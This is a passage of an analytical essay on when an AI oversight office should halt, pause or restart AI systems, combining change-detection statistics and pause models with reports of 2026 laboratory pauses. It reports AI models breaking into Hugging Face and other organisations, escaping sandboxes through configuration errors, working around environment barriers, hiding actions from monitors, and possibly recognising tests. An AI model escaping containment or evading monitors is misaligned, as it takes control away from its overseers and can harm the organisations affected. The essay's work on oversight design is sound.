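Eva Regnier measured this trade-off in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008). She used the tracks of past hurricanes to build a statistical model of how Atlantic storms move, then calculated how much uncertainty remains at each lead time. Given typical evacuation times, if officials accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76 percent of their evacuations will be false alarms. Reducing the lead time that major population centres need from 72 hours to 48 could save an average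 of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

These savings do not require improvements in forecasting. A city that can evacuate a day faster can wait for the next day's forecast before deciding. Similarly, if the office shortens the delay before a halt takes effect, it can wait for more evidence before ordering one.

In the constant-hazard example, when the hazard is 0.1, cutting the delay from six months to one month helps as much as raising the evidence rate from 0.5 to about 0.58 a year. When the hazard is 1, the evidence rate would have to rise to about 1.24 to match that cut, roughly two and a half times its original level. An office that fears it is losing control quickly should therefore be willing to spend a lot on rehearsals, clear authority and working shutdown tools, even if that means fewer audits. If the hazard is low, a modest improvement in the audits helps as much as the shorter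 delay.

The comparison with hurricanes overstates the value of waiting in one respect. A storm's path gets easier to predict as it nears the coast, and forecasters can check their methods against many earlier storms. Evidence about AI, however, may become less reliable as the danger approaches, if more capable models are better at recognising when they are being tested. In that case, a shorter halt delay would still give the office more time, but the extra evidence might be of little use.

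## When the danger begins at an unknown date

The earlier models assumed that the AI systems were either dangerous or safe throughout. But a developer may replace a safe system with a dangerous one, or make a safe system dangerous through further training or a new tool. The office then has to find out whether the systems are still safe, and clean results become weaker evidence of this as they age.

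Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. Page later proposed adding up the evidence from past measurements too, which detects small faults better.

### Shiryaev's problem

In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev worked out the best rule for detecting a change that has a constant chance ρ of happening in each period if it has not happened yet. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) sets the loss at 1 for a false alarm and c for every observation after the change. Shiryaev's rule raises the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has happened reaches a fixed threshold. The threshold stays fixed for the same reason that Wald's lines do.

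For the office, the change is the onset of danger. Each month the office first allows for the chance that danger has just begun, which raises the probability from p to p + (1 − p) × ρ. It then updates on the test result as usual. In odds, the two steps together are

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio.

When ρ is zero, this is the ordinary rule for a fixed hypothesis. The systems may also be dangerous from the start, and *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) includes a probability for that case in its version of the problem.

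### A year of monthly tests

Suppose the systems are safe today but have a 1 percent chance of becoming dangerous each month, and the office runs the stronger test every month. The test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by 8 and a clean result multiplies them by 2/9.

| Month | Result | Probability of danger before the test | After the test |
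|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 1.00% | 0.22% |
| 2 | Clean | 1.22% | 0.27% |
| 3 | Clean | 1.27% | 0.29% |
| 12 | Clean | 1.29% | 0.29% |
| 13 | Flag | 1.29% | 9.4% |
| 14 | Flag | 10.3% | 48% |

From the third month on, clean results no longer lower the probability noticeably. Each one only cancels the risk that the new month has added. If L is the likelihood ratio of a clean result, the odds settle at

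ρ × L / (1 − ρ − L),

which is 0.0029 here. With the weaker audits, which flag 60 and 20 percent, they settle at 0.0102, just above the break-even odds of 1 to 100.

An office that started with a 1 percent probability of danger and wrongly assumed the state was fixed would lower that probability to about 1 in 7 billion after twelve clean months. It would then need nine flags in a row to get back to 1 percent. If the danger began in month 13, the office could dismiss eight straight months of flags as bad luck.

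The two models also give different results for months without tests. Under a fixed hypothesis, continued control lowers the estimate of danger between tests, which *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2016) calls "leaning towards denial". When danger can begin at any time, an office that skips its tests for six months should raise its estimate from 0.3 percent to 6.1 percent. Observing that it still has control would offset a little of this rise, but very little if the hazard is 0.1 a year.

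The onset chance of 1 percent a month is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. After a long clean record, a flag raises the probability of danger to only about 1 percent if the onset chance is 0.1 percent a month, but to 35 percent if it is 5 percent a month.

### False halts and late ones

The office can halt on the first flag or wait for two in a row. The next table compares these rules for systems that are safe at the start. It assumes that danger begins just before a test and that the office then loses control at a constant hazard rate. C/B is 1/100, and losses are in units of B, relative to a halt at the moment danger begins.

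| Rule | Halts ordered before any danger | Average tests to a halt once danger begins | Loss at a hazard of 0.1 a year | Loss at 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 91% | 1.25 | 0.0093 | 0.0091 |
| Two flags in a row | 47% | 2.7 | 0.0121 | 0.0055 |

At the higher hazard, the office should halt on the first flag, although nine in ten of those halts are premature. At the lower hazard, it does better to wait for the second flag. Halting today, and so never running the systems, would lose 0.0100. At the higher hazard, halting on the first flag is only slightly better than that.

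With the same monthly tests, a hazard of 0.1 and a state that never changes, the office should wait to halt the system until the probability of danger reaches about 40 percent. In this example, it should halt at 9.4 percent. The threshold is lower because a constant chance of onset means danger will eventually begin, so leaving a safe system running preserves its benefits only until danger begins or a later flag stops it. C therefore covers only the benefits of safe operation before onset. If some systems would stay safe forever, C would be larger and the office should wait for a higher probability of danger before halting.

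Some officials may prefer to limit false halts directly. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives a rule that keeps the chance of a false alarm below α by stopping when the probability of a change reaches 1 − α. With a limit of 10 percent, the office would need four flags in a row after a long clean record, since three raise the probability only to 88 percent. The limit does not account for how quickly control may disappear after the danger begins.

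Veeravalli and Banerjee also give an approximation for the average delay when α is small:

delay ≈ |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|).

D is the evidence rate per test, 1.36 for the stronger test. The second term, about 0.01, is what the office learns from the passage of time alone, since danger is more likely to have begun the longer it waits. With a good test, this term is negligible. But if 90 percent of dangerous systems pass as safe, D falls to about 0.02, and the second term makes up a third of the total. An office with no useful test can only choose a halt date in advance. If danger has a 1 percent chance of beginning each month, the probability that it has begun passes one half after 69 months.

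Page's method, known as CuSum, suits an office that has no basis for choosing ρ. The office keeps a running score, adding ln 8, or 2.1, for each flag and subtracting 1.5 for each clean result. It resets the score to zero whenever it would turn negative, so an old run of clean results cannot cancel a new flag. If the office halts at a score of 4, two flags in a row trigger a halt, and a safe system would cause a false halt about once in nine years. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, CuSum gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms. The office still has to choose how often it can tolerate a false halt.

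### Old safety evidence after an upgrade

A constant monthly chance of danger beginning fits gradual changes such as continual training. If danger can begin only with a new release, the office knows when to look for it. *On the Wiener disorder problem* (2010) analyses this case, where the change can begin only at one of a series of visible shocks.

Suppose the office has a year of clean monthly results for the old version and puts the chance that it is dangerous at practically zero. The developer then releases an upgrade that has a 10 percent chance of introducing danger. The estimate jumps to 10 percent, and even ten years of clean results would not have made it lower. If the office had never tested the old version and had put the chance of danger at 2 percent, the estimate after the upgrade would be 11.8 percent, so the year of testing lowered it by less than two percentage points.

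New tests are far more informative. One clean result on the upgraded model lowers the probability of danger to 2.4 percent, and three lower it to 0.1 percent. A flag on the first test raises it to 47 percent, compared with only 9.4 percent for a flag after a quiet year in the monthly example. One release a year with a 10 percent chance of danger carries almost the same yearly risk as 1 percent a month, but the office can concentrate its tests in the weeks after the release. Ideally, it would run them before the release, when the upgraded model has had no chance to spread.

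Old results can still help the office judge how risky upgrades are in general. If each upgrade had a 10 percent chance of introducing danger, ten in a row would be harmless only 35 percent of the time, so a record of ten harmless upgrades is some reason to lower that estimate. But it is a weak reason if the next upgrade is a much larger step than the previous ten.

An upgrade may also change the test's error rates, as the small experiment with Anthropic's Fable models suggested. If the office doesn't know exactly how systems behave before and after the change, a fixed threshold on the probability of danger is no longer the best rule, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery*. Two offices that both put the probability of danger at 5 percent may then face different futures, because one knows its test well and the other is still learning how often its test raises false alarms.

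### Growing harm and limited time

In Shiryaev's problem, each month of undetected danger adds the same penalty. *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) instead uses a penalty that grows exponentially with the delay. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) suggests that an exponential penalty may suit cases in which losses grow exponentially after the change. A model that keeps copying itself to new computers could be such a case.

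The probability of danger is then not enough to decide whether to halt. Suppose one office has just allowed an upgrade with a 10 percent chance of danger. Another allowed a similar upgrade five months ago, and its test results since then have cancelled out, leaving the chance at 10 percent. If the total harm from a dangerous upgrade starts at one unit and doubles every month, waiting another month adds one unit in the first case and 32 in the second. The second office should therefore halt at a lower probability. *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (2010) uses another statistic alongside the probability of a change when the penalty for delay is exponential. In effect, the office has to give more weight to the possibility that the danger began long ago.

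Exponential harm also makes it much worse to wait for a second flag. If the office halts on the first flag, each extra month of delay is a fifth as likely as the month before, and the average harm at the halt is 1.3 units. If it waits for two flags in a row, each extra month is slightly more than half as likely as the last, and the harm doubles each month. The average harm is then infinite, although the average delay is less than two months. The harm cannot actually exceed B, but rare long delays would still account for most of the expected loss.

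An office could have a similar reason to hurry even if harm grew steadily. *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) shows that Poor's penalty is a special case of risk-sensitive control, in which the decision-maker gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Officials who fear one very late halt more than several slightly late ones would act as if harm grew exponentially.

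If the time for detection is limited, the threshold changes as the end approaches. In *The Wiener Disorder Problem with Finite Horizon*, Gapeev and Peskir solve the problem for a continuous noisy signal and replace the fixed threshold with a curve over time. They show that the curve, which has no simple formula, is the only solution of a particular equation. As in the earlier models with a last date, an office with more time left can always copy the plan of one with less, so the threshold never rises as time passes if the onset chance and the losses stay the same.

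### Danger already under way

In quickest detection, tests can reveal the danger as soon as it begins. But hidden copies of a model might cause no visible trouble for years. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study catastrophes that somebody sets off without noticing. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack appears some time before the ice breaks. A skater who turns back in between will be closer to the shore when it breaks, but the planner in their model can't see the crack.

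The planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air or the number of infected people. Once the stock passes an unknown level, a catastrophe is certain to follow after a random delay. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that earlier steps have already triggered it, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a single past step had a chance F of triggering it, and the catastrophe then arrives at a rate a per year, the legacy after t quiet years is

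F × e^(−at) / (1 − F + F × e^(−at)).

Suppose the office let a model expand into many more data centres, and the expansion had a 20 percent chance of setting off a hidden danger.

| Quiet years since the expansion | Legacy if the average delay is 2 years | If it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |

An uneventful period therefore reassures us only about steps already taken, and only if it is long compared with the delay. Suppose the office allows a new expansion every year, each with a 5 percent chance of setting off the danger, and nothing has visibly gone wrong. If the delay averages ten years, the legacy (the chance that an earlier expansion has already set off the danger) climbs to 28 percent after ten years and eventually approaches 50 percent. If the delay averages two years, the legacy levels off at about 8 percent.

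Liski and Salanié prove that whether a higher legacy calls for more caution depends on what the planner can still do about the damage. They compare two levels of the stock: the level at which the planner would stop experimenting if it knew that nothing had been triggered, and the level it would aim for if it knew that the catastrophe was on its way. When the second level is higher, because cutting back would barely reduce the damage, a higher legacy leads the planner to experiment more and enjoy the benefits while they last. In one simulated epidemic, a planner that puts great weight on the economy starts with 32 infected people, in the model's units. It would let infections rise to 50 if it knew that no catastrophe was pending, and to 110 if it knew that one was.

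When cutting back does reduce the damage, a higher legacy makes the planner more cautious. A second simulation starts at 230 infections. The best policy begins with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher. If no catastrophe comes, the planner becomes more confident and lets infections rise back to 230, but no higher.

The office's decision depends on what a halt would achieve after a hidden escape. If the copies run on servers that no order can reach, a halt is useless against them, so a higher legacy lowers S and weakens the case for halting, as in the break-even rule. But if the copies depend on data centres that officials can close, a halt still limits the damage. A high legacy is then a reason to act at once, and to consider resuming after a long enough quiet period. Tankov (2025) reaches a related conclusion about climate policy with uncertain tipping points,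 where the best plan alternates between strong and weak emissions cuts as the perceived danger changes.

### Tipping points and steps that proved safe

An uneventful period is much stronger evidence of safety if a catastrophe would follow its trigger immediately. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) assume that the climate changes permanently once warming crosses an unknown threshold, and that the policymaker notices at once. Under these assumptions, any temperature the world has already reached without a shift is certainly safe, even if the world reached it only recently.

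The next step is not safer, though. In their main case, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C, so the chance of crossing it in one step is

(new temperature − old temperature) / (4.27 − old temperature).

Warming from 1 to 1.5 degrees has a 15 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Warming from 3 to 3.5, after everything up to 3 has proved safe, has a 39 percent chance, because the threshold must lie in the small range that remains. An increase this large depends on assuming that a threshold exists. If, at 1 degree, there is an even chance that no threshold exists, the two figures are 8 and 11 percent. The risk still rises after a record of safe steps, but by less, because each safe step also makes it more likely that there is no threshold.

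In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45 percent and lower peak warming by up to half a degree. Their later article, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time.

If the office's problem worked this way, the office could treat the largest number of data centres in which a model has run as proven safe, and test only before expanding further. Liski and Salanié object that the assumption of immediate learning fits most real cases badly. If accidents come after a long delay, the absence of one so far may mainly reflect decisions made years ago, and so be weak evidence that today's scale is safe.

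Lemoine and Traeger find that delays also affect how long it is worth staying at the edge of the known safe range. When temperature in their model responds immediately to carbon dioxide, the best policy is to spend most of a century at the highest level of warming known to be safe. When warming lags behind emissions, staying there is no longer worthwhile, and the temperature peaks only after the carbon dioxide level has begun to fall. An office that approves data centres years before they open similarly has to stop approving them well before the scale reaches the limit it wants to keep.

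## Halting for a limited time and restarting

Most of the models so far have treated a halt as permanent. If the systems turn out to be safe, a temporary halt, or pause, loses less than a permanent one. A pause may also preserve the chance to regain control while tests run, because systems that are switched off have fewer ways to escape. But an office that can pause systems has to decide when to restart them as well as when to halt them.

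### What a pause is worth

In the earlier example with a single wait, the probability of danger is 2 percent and the office expects one good test result. Suppose control has only a 0.6 chance of surviving the wait. A permanent halt is worth 0.0102 × B and waiting is worth 0.0086 × B, so without the option to pause, the office should halt permanently. If it can pause for the test and restart after a clean result, its plan is worth 0.0150 × B, as calculated earlier, provided nothing escapes during the pause. The option to pause is therefore worth up to 0.0048 × B, nearly half of C, the cost of a permanent false halt.

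A pause is worth less if control would probably have lasted anyway.

| Survival chance if the systems keep running | Best choice without a pause | Value of that choice | Most a pause is worth, as a share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Wait | 0.0142 | 8% |
| 0.89 | Wait | 0.0133 | 18% |
| 0.80 | Wait | 0.0118 | 32% |
| 0.60 | Permanent halt | 0.0102 | 48% |

The loss from many pauses should be smaller than this. If the benefits of safe systems would arrive evenly forever, and the office discounts them by 3 percent a year, losing one year of benefits amounts to about 3 percent of C. Disruption to customers and the work of restarting add to that loss.

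A pause may protect the ability to regain control less well than a permanent halt, because a company that plans to restart has to keep the weights, and somebody may steal them. If the loss from the pause is 10 percent of C, the pause is better than a permanent halt only if the chance that control lasts through it is above 76 percent.

Officials may also never lift the pause. Even with that risk, pausing in this example is no worse than ordering a permanent halt today, but it can be worse than waiting. With a survival chance of 0.89 and no other downside to pausing, the office should pause rather than wait only if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is below about 37 percent.

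### Why the office needs two thresholds

An office that halted and restarted at the same probability of danger might switch data centres off after one bad result and on again after two good ones. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) analyses a similar problem, in which a firm pays once to enter a market and again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm should enter only when the price is well above the level that would cover its costs, and leave only when the price is well below it. At prices in between, it should carry on as it is, because the next movement may make a switch unnecessary. Dixit found that even small switching costs produce a large gap between the entry and exit prices.

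The constant-hazard model can be extended to give both thresholds for the office. Let c be the loss from keeping safe systems off for a year, and K the extra cost of stopping and restarting them once. Assume that a pause stops the loss of control completely, that evidence arrives equally fast whether the systems are on or off, and that later years count as much as earlier ones. If K is zero, the office should halt above, and restart below, odds of

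(c/B) × (1/λ + 1/I).

If K is positive, let R be the halting odds divided by the restarting odds, and let γ = 1 + λ/I. Then

restarting odds = (c/B) ÷ [I × (1 − (R − 1)/(R^γ − 1))],

and R has to satisfy

K/B = restarting odds × (R − 1) × (1 − 1/γ) − (c/B) × ln R ÷ I.

The table sets λ to 0.1, I to 0.5 and C/B to 1/100, as before. The loss from a one-year pause is a tenth of C.

| Cost of stopping and restarting once, as a share of C | Halt when the probability of danger reaches | Restart when it falls to | Average pause if the systems are safe |
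|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | None |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 1.6 years |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 3.3 years |

A permanent halt requires 5.7 percent on the same assumptions, so the office should be much readier to pause than to halt for good. Even with a switching cost of 1 percent of C, equal to five weeks of pause, the odds at which the office should halt are more than twice the odds at which it should restart. Pauses are long because evidence arrives slowly. At a switching cost of 10 percent, pausing safe systems loses about a third of C on average, so an office that expects "a few months" may be badly underestimating the pause it is about to order.

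### When a pause yields no new evidence

Audits can continue during a pause, but incidents in ordinary use stop. In the earlier examples, one strong test a year gave an evidence rate of 1.36, and visible incidents gave 1.27. An office that relied on both would learn about half as fast during a pause. It would also have to stop treating continued control as a sign of safety, since a system that is switched off has no chance to escape.

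If no evidence arrives during the pause, the office ends it facing the same choice with the same odds, and has lost the benefits the systems would have provided in the meantime. Weak evidence can be just as useless. In the one-wait example, even a clean result from the weaker audits leaves the odds above break-even, so the office would never restart.

A pause without tests can still make sense if something else will change. A dangerous date may pass, a government may finish building an Off Switch, or engineers may make the systems safer.

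### Pausing to fix the systems

In the models discussed so far, a pause helps the office learn whether the systems are dangerous but does not change them. Gan studies a pause that makes them safer. In his model, the hazard of catastrophe is known, and safety research lowers it.

His numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of AI forecasters published in August 2026. It proposes four ways for the US government to slow the leading laboratories. The simplest is a pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until a more lasting rule is ready, so the restart depends more on the government's preparations than on evidence about the models. The second sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third bars companies from using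 models less than nine months old for AI research. The fourth caps the existential risk from each company, for example at 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group considers this the best option if governments can carry it out competently.

In the group's worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75 percent, or about 40 percent with the risk cap. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the risk figures only as an example.

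Gan supposes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the reduction to 40 percent. From this he works out how productive safety research would have to be: one month at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He can then calculate the value of pausing for a month at any point:

value of a month = m × A − w.

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and w is the hazard from keeping the current model in use for that month without developing a stronger one. At the start, this is

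0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117.

Later months of a pause remove less hazard because earlier months have already removed some of it. A full year lowers the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, which corresponds to the 40 percent that Gan assumed. Because Gan assumed this result, the calculation is useful mainly for comparing different pauses and is not evidence that a pause would work.

| Use of compute during the pause | Learning speed | Value of a month at the start | When a pause stops being worthwhile |
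|---|---|---|---|
| Everything serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | Month 14.8 |
| Usual share for safety research | 1 | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research switches to safety | 2.16 | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |

The value eventually turns negative because by then the current model is dangerous to keep and little hazard remains that new knowledge could prevent. At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.20 a month at the end, and three-quarters of the danger occurs in the last three months.

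This hazard rises steeply, which in the earlier models was a reason to delay a halt, but in Gan's basic scenario it is better to pause at once. The results differ because the office gains test results by waiting, while Gan's laboratory gains nothing, since its safety research is never more productive than at the start.

### When a later pause is better

Safety research may become more productive as models improve, and lessons from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. Gan compares 12-month pauses under each of these possibilities. Each pause starts from a 75 percent risk and switches capability research to safety research.

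| Productivity of safety research at the end | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
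| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown is most valuable late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, that advantage justifies waiting only if knowledge gained early also loses much of its value. Even then, an immediate pause achieves most of what a pause at the best time would.

A laboratory under a risk ceiling has less freedom, because a pause cannot undo a breach. Gan checks that the hazard stayed below the ceiling until the pause begins, that it will stay below during the pause, and that the pause is long enough to keep all later development below the ceiling but no longer than the year a rival would need to catch up.

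With the technology in the last row of the table and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Any earlier, a year of research is not productive enough to protect the final models, and any later, the laboratory has already exceeded the ceiling. The best permitted start is month 13.5, compared with month 9.2 without a ceiling, and it lowers the risk by 43.2 points. A ceiling of 0.30 would still allow the laboratory to start in month 9.2. At 0.049, which is close to the AI Futures Project's suggested cap for three companies, no start works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

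A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also leave the total risk high. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for the 30 months that Gan allows, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. His simulated policies have a much lower chance only because their hazard is usually far below the ceiling.

### How far to trust Gan's figures

The 75 percent is well above the other estimates Gan cites, which include 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 from a group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. If the figure were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, a month's pause at the start would save about 0.009 instead of 0.117. A and w would shrink in proportion, so a pause would stop being worthwhile on the same date. But customers would lose as much as before for less than a tenth of the benefit.

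Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. If it is less than 0.57 of the value Gan derives, no policy in his scenario can meet both the ceiling of 0.049 and the one-year limit on delay. Even if it is zero, an immediate year-long pause lowers the risk in the scenario by 4.7 points, although it prolongs the danger from existing models. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. This result depends on the assumption that developing a model twice as fast makes each month only twice as dangerous. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly danger, the accumulated computing power could make the restart more dangerous than uninterrupted development. Even without this effect, a pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8 and yields no safety knowledge.

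The model also assumes that laboratories follow the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level of capability. It compares the rule with a simple fixed deadline. The AI Futures Project also points out that a takeover has no single date. If the 75 percent refers to a late stage, the recovery window would close earlier than Gan's hazard implies.

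### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favours reaching superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now, who can expect to live another 40 years on average, and he assumes that safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. On life expectancy alone, they should accept up to a 97 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40.

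Waiting is still worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk quickly enough. Bostrom expects this work to progress fastest just after the capability exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for five more years, and 2 percent after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when progress slows.

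Bostrom and Gan differ partly in what they count. Bostrom weighs the risk against the lives lost by waiting, while Gan reports risk and lost services separately, without deciding how to weigh one against the other. Bostrom also leaves out future generations, though he notes that very long delays could be best for them if the delays made extinction less likely.

Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when safety research is most productive. If it becomes more productive as AI grows more capable, and early lessons become less useful over time, Gan's best time to pause also moves later, closer to what Bostrom advises.

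For the office, the most important difference between the two models is how dangerous a finished but undeployed system is. In Bostrom's basic model, the AI is launched at a distinct moment and causes no catastrophe before then. In Gan's, the laboratory's current system is dangerous throughout the pause, and near the end this danger outweighs anything that research can achieve. The AI systems that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one, so Bostrom's assumption looks too optimistic unless laboratories get better at containing their systems. In his own results, the best wait gets shorter when waiting becomes more dangerous. At an initial risk of 20 percent, it falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the yearly death rate doubles during the pause.

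He also models a pause used both to fix the system and to find out how risky it is. The best plan is then to deploy early if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it fails. Adding tests lengthens the average wait by almost two years in one of his scenarios and shortens it by two years in another.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If officials pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later pause that would have been useful. Development may also move to less careful organisations or countries, and a brief moratorium may quietly become permanent. Refusal of a later pause is a loss of authority, so it belongs in C. Moving development elsewhere lowers the chance that the pause protects the window. A permanent moratorium matters only if the office would otherwise have left the systems running.

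### The laboratory pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. Longer pauses in training followed, mostly in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the August pauses to the break-in and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also moved resources towards safety. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that, as of 26 August, the company had resumed some smaller training runs but not its largest planned one. According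 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August.

The September pause has also ended. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

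| What OpenAI paused | Trigger | Length | What had to happen before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, in the summer | Harden and attack-test the research environments, and expand monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | Use smaller runs to check behaviour and safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment |
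| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Have AI agents try to escape, repair the weaknesses they find, and block internet access |

Anthropic also paused work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

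These pauses were mainly to fix containment. The hold on OpenAI's largest run came closest to a pause to gather evidence, because the company wanted evidence about the models' alignment as well as its own security. OpenAI also continued with smaller runs, which avoided the problem of a pause that produces no evidence.

None of them was a halt at scale, so each lost far less than C. They were also so short that keeping systems off did little by itself to preserve the ability to halt. If the hazard is 0.1 a year, switching everything off for 11 days avoids only a 0.3 percent chance of losing control. The repairs could help much more. If they permanently lowered the hazard from 0.10 to 0.08 a year, the chance of still being able to halt after five years would rise from 61 to 67 percent.

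It is harder to say whether the restart conditions were strict enough. During the August pause, OpenAI had hardened its research environments and tested them by attacking them, yet a model escaped through a configuration error on 20 September. During the next pause, the company's test agents found previously unknown flaws and, according to the Tribune, used them to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is better evidence than it had before, because the tests could find serious faults. But the September escape is a reason to put less weight on a clean result from OpenAI's next search.

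An OpenAI post from July reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their environment, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying and looked for ways around it. A research environment that contained one generation of models may therefore fail to contain the next, even if nobody has changed it.

The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but in late October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood had still not verified the repairs.

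## Writing the rule down and testing it for errors

When an office receives an alarming result, knowing what a halt would do to hospitals, companies and its own budget may affect how it judges the evidence. Writing down the halting rule before the results come in avoids part of this problem. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* included setting risk thresholds in advance among its suggested practices for AI companies.

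### What the rule contains

The office in the earlier examples might write this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Probability of danger 2%, C/B 1/100 |
| Evidence that counts | One strong test a year by an outside auditor; repeats of the same set-up count once |
| Likelihood ratios | 8 for a flag, 2/9 for a clean result |
| Hazard and halt delay | Hazard doubles every year, with a 60% chance of keeping control for five years; six months to carry out an order |
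| Threshold schedule | 16% today, then 9.1%, 5.3%, 3.4%, 2.2% and 1.2% after the five yearly tests |
| Who decides | The director; if she does nothing within seven days of a crossing, the order goes out |
| What reopens the assumptions | A new release, a copy outside the owner's control, a halt drill that takes over six months, a test that misses a new model organism |

The rule has to state the likelihood ratios because a small adjustment afterwards can cancel a halt. If the first test flags the systems, the probability of danger rises from 2 to 14 percent, above the 9.1 percent threshold. Suppose officials then decide the test was less reliable than they had thought and give the flag a ratio of only 4. The probability is now 7.5 percent, and the systems keep running. For kinds of evidence nobody foresaw, the office can ask experts who haven't seen the result how often dangerous and safe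 systems would produce each possible finding.

Outsiders should also be able to check the evidence. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI suggested that companies prove that their safeguards work whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and an office that used perplexity as a trigger would have to rely on the developer's word.

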